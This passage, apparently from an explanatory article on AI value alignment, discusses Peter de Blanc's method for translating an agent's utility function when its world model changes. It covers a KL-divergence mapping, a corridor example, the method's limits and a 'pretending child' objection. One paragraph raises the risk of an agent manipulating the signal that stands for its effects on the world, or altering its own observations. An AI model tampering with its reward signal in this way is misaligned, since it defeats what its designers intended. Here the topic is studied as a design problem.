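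Σ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The sum runs over the actions, and D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for all the starting states. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, but this version matches de Blanc's description of them.)

In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps, improved them step by step and kept the best result of ten runs:

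| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as we would expect. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the second square. An agent with that goal now gives the middle square half the value, only because the middle square behaves partly like the old second square.

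De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. The program also found several solutions that no small change would improve. He suggests that, before switching the agent on, a programmer could translate its utility function into every model it might adopt. But this works only for models that someone can specify in advance, so it doesn't help with concepts that nobody has formed yet.

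A more basic objection is that two states can lead to the same predictions but differ in value. Suppose a parent wants her child to be happy, and her model has only the states "happy" and "sad". She then learns that children sometimes pretend to be happy. If a pretending child looks and behaves like a happy one, "really happy" and "pretending" will both correspond to the old "happy", and the method will value them equally. Most parents would say they never wanted the pretence, but her old model doesn't contain that information.

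Defining utility in terms of the agent's observations avoids translation, because they stay the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the agent might manipulate a signal that only stands for those effects. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining utility on the model of the environment that the agent learns, so that the agent has no reason to deceive itself by altering its observations. The designer still needs some assumptions about what that model will contain.

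*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values come from an immense variety of mechanisms spread throughout the body, and that a rigid goal can't determine every decision of an intelligence flexible enough for a complex world. On this view, there is no single utility function to translate. If that is right, an agent might lose one of its concepts without losing all its values. But it would still have to decide how each value that depended on the old concept applies in the new model, and it might have to resolve conflicts among those decisions.
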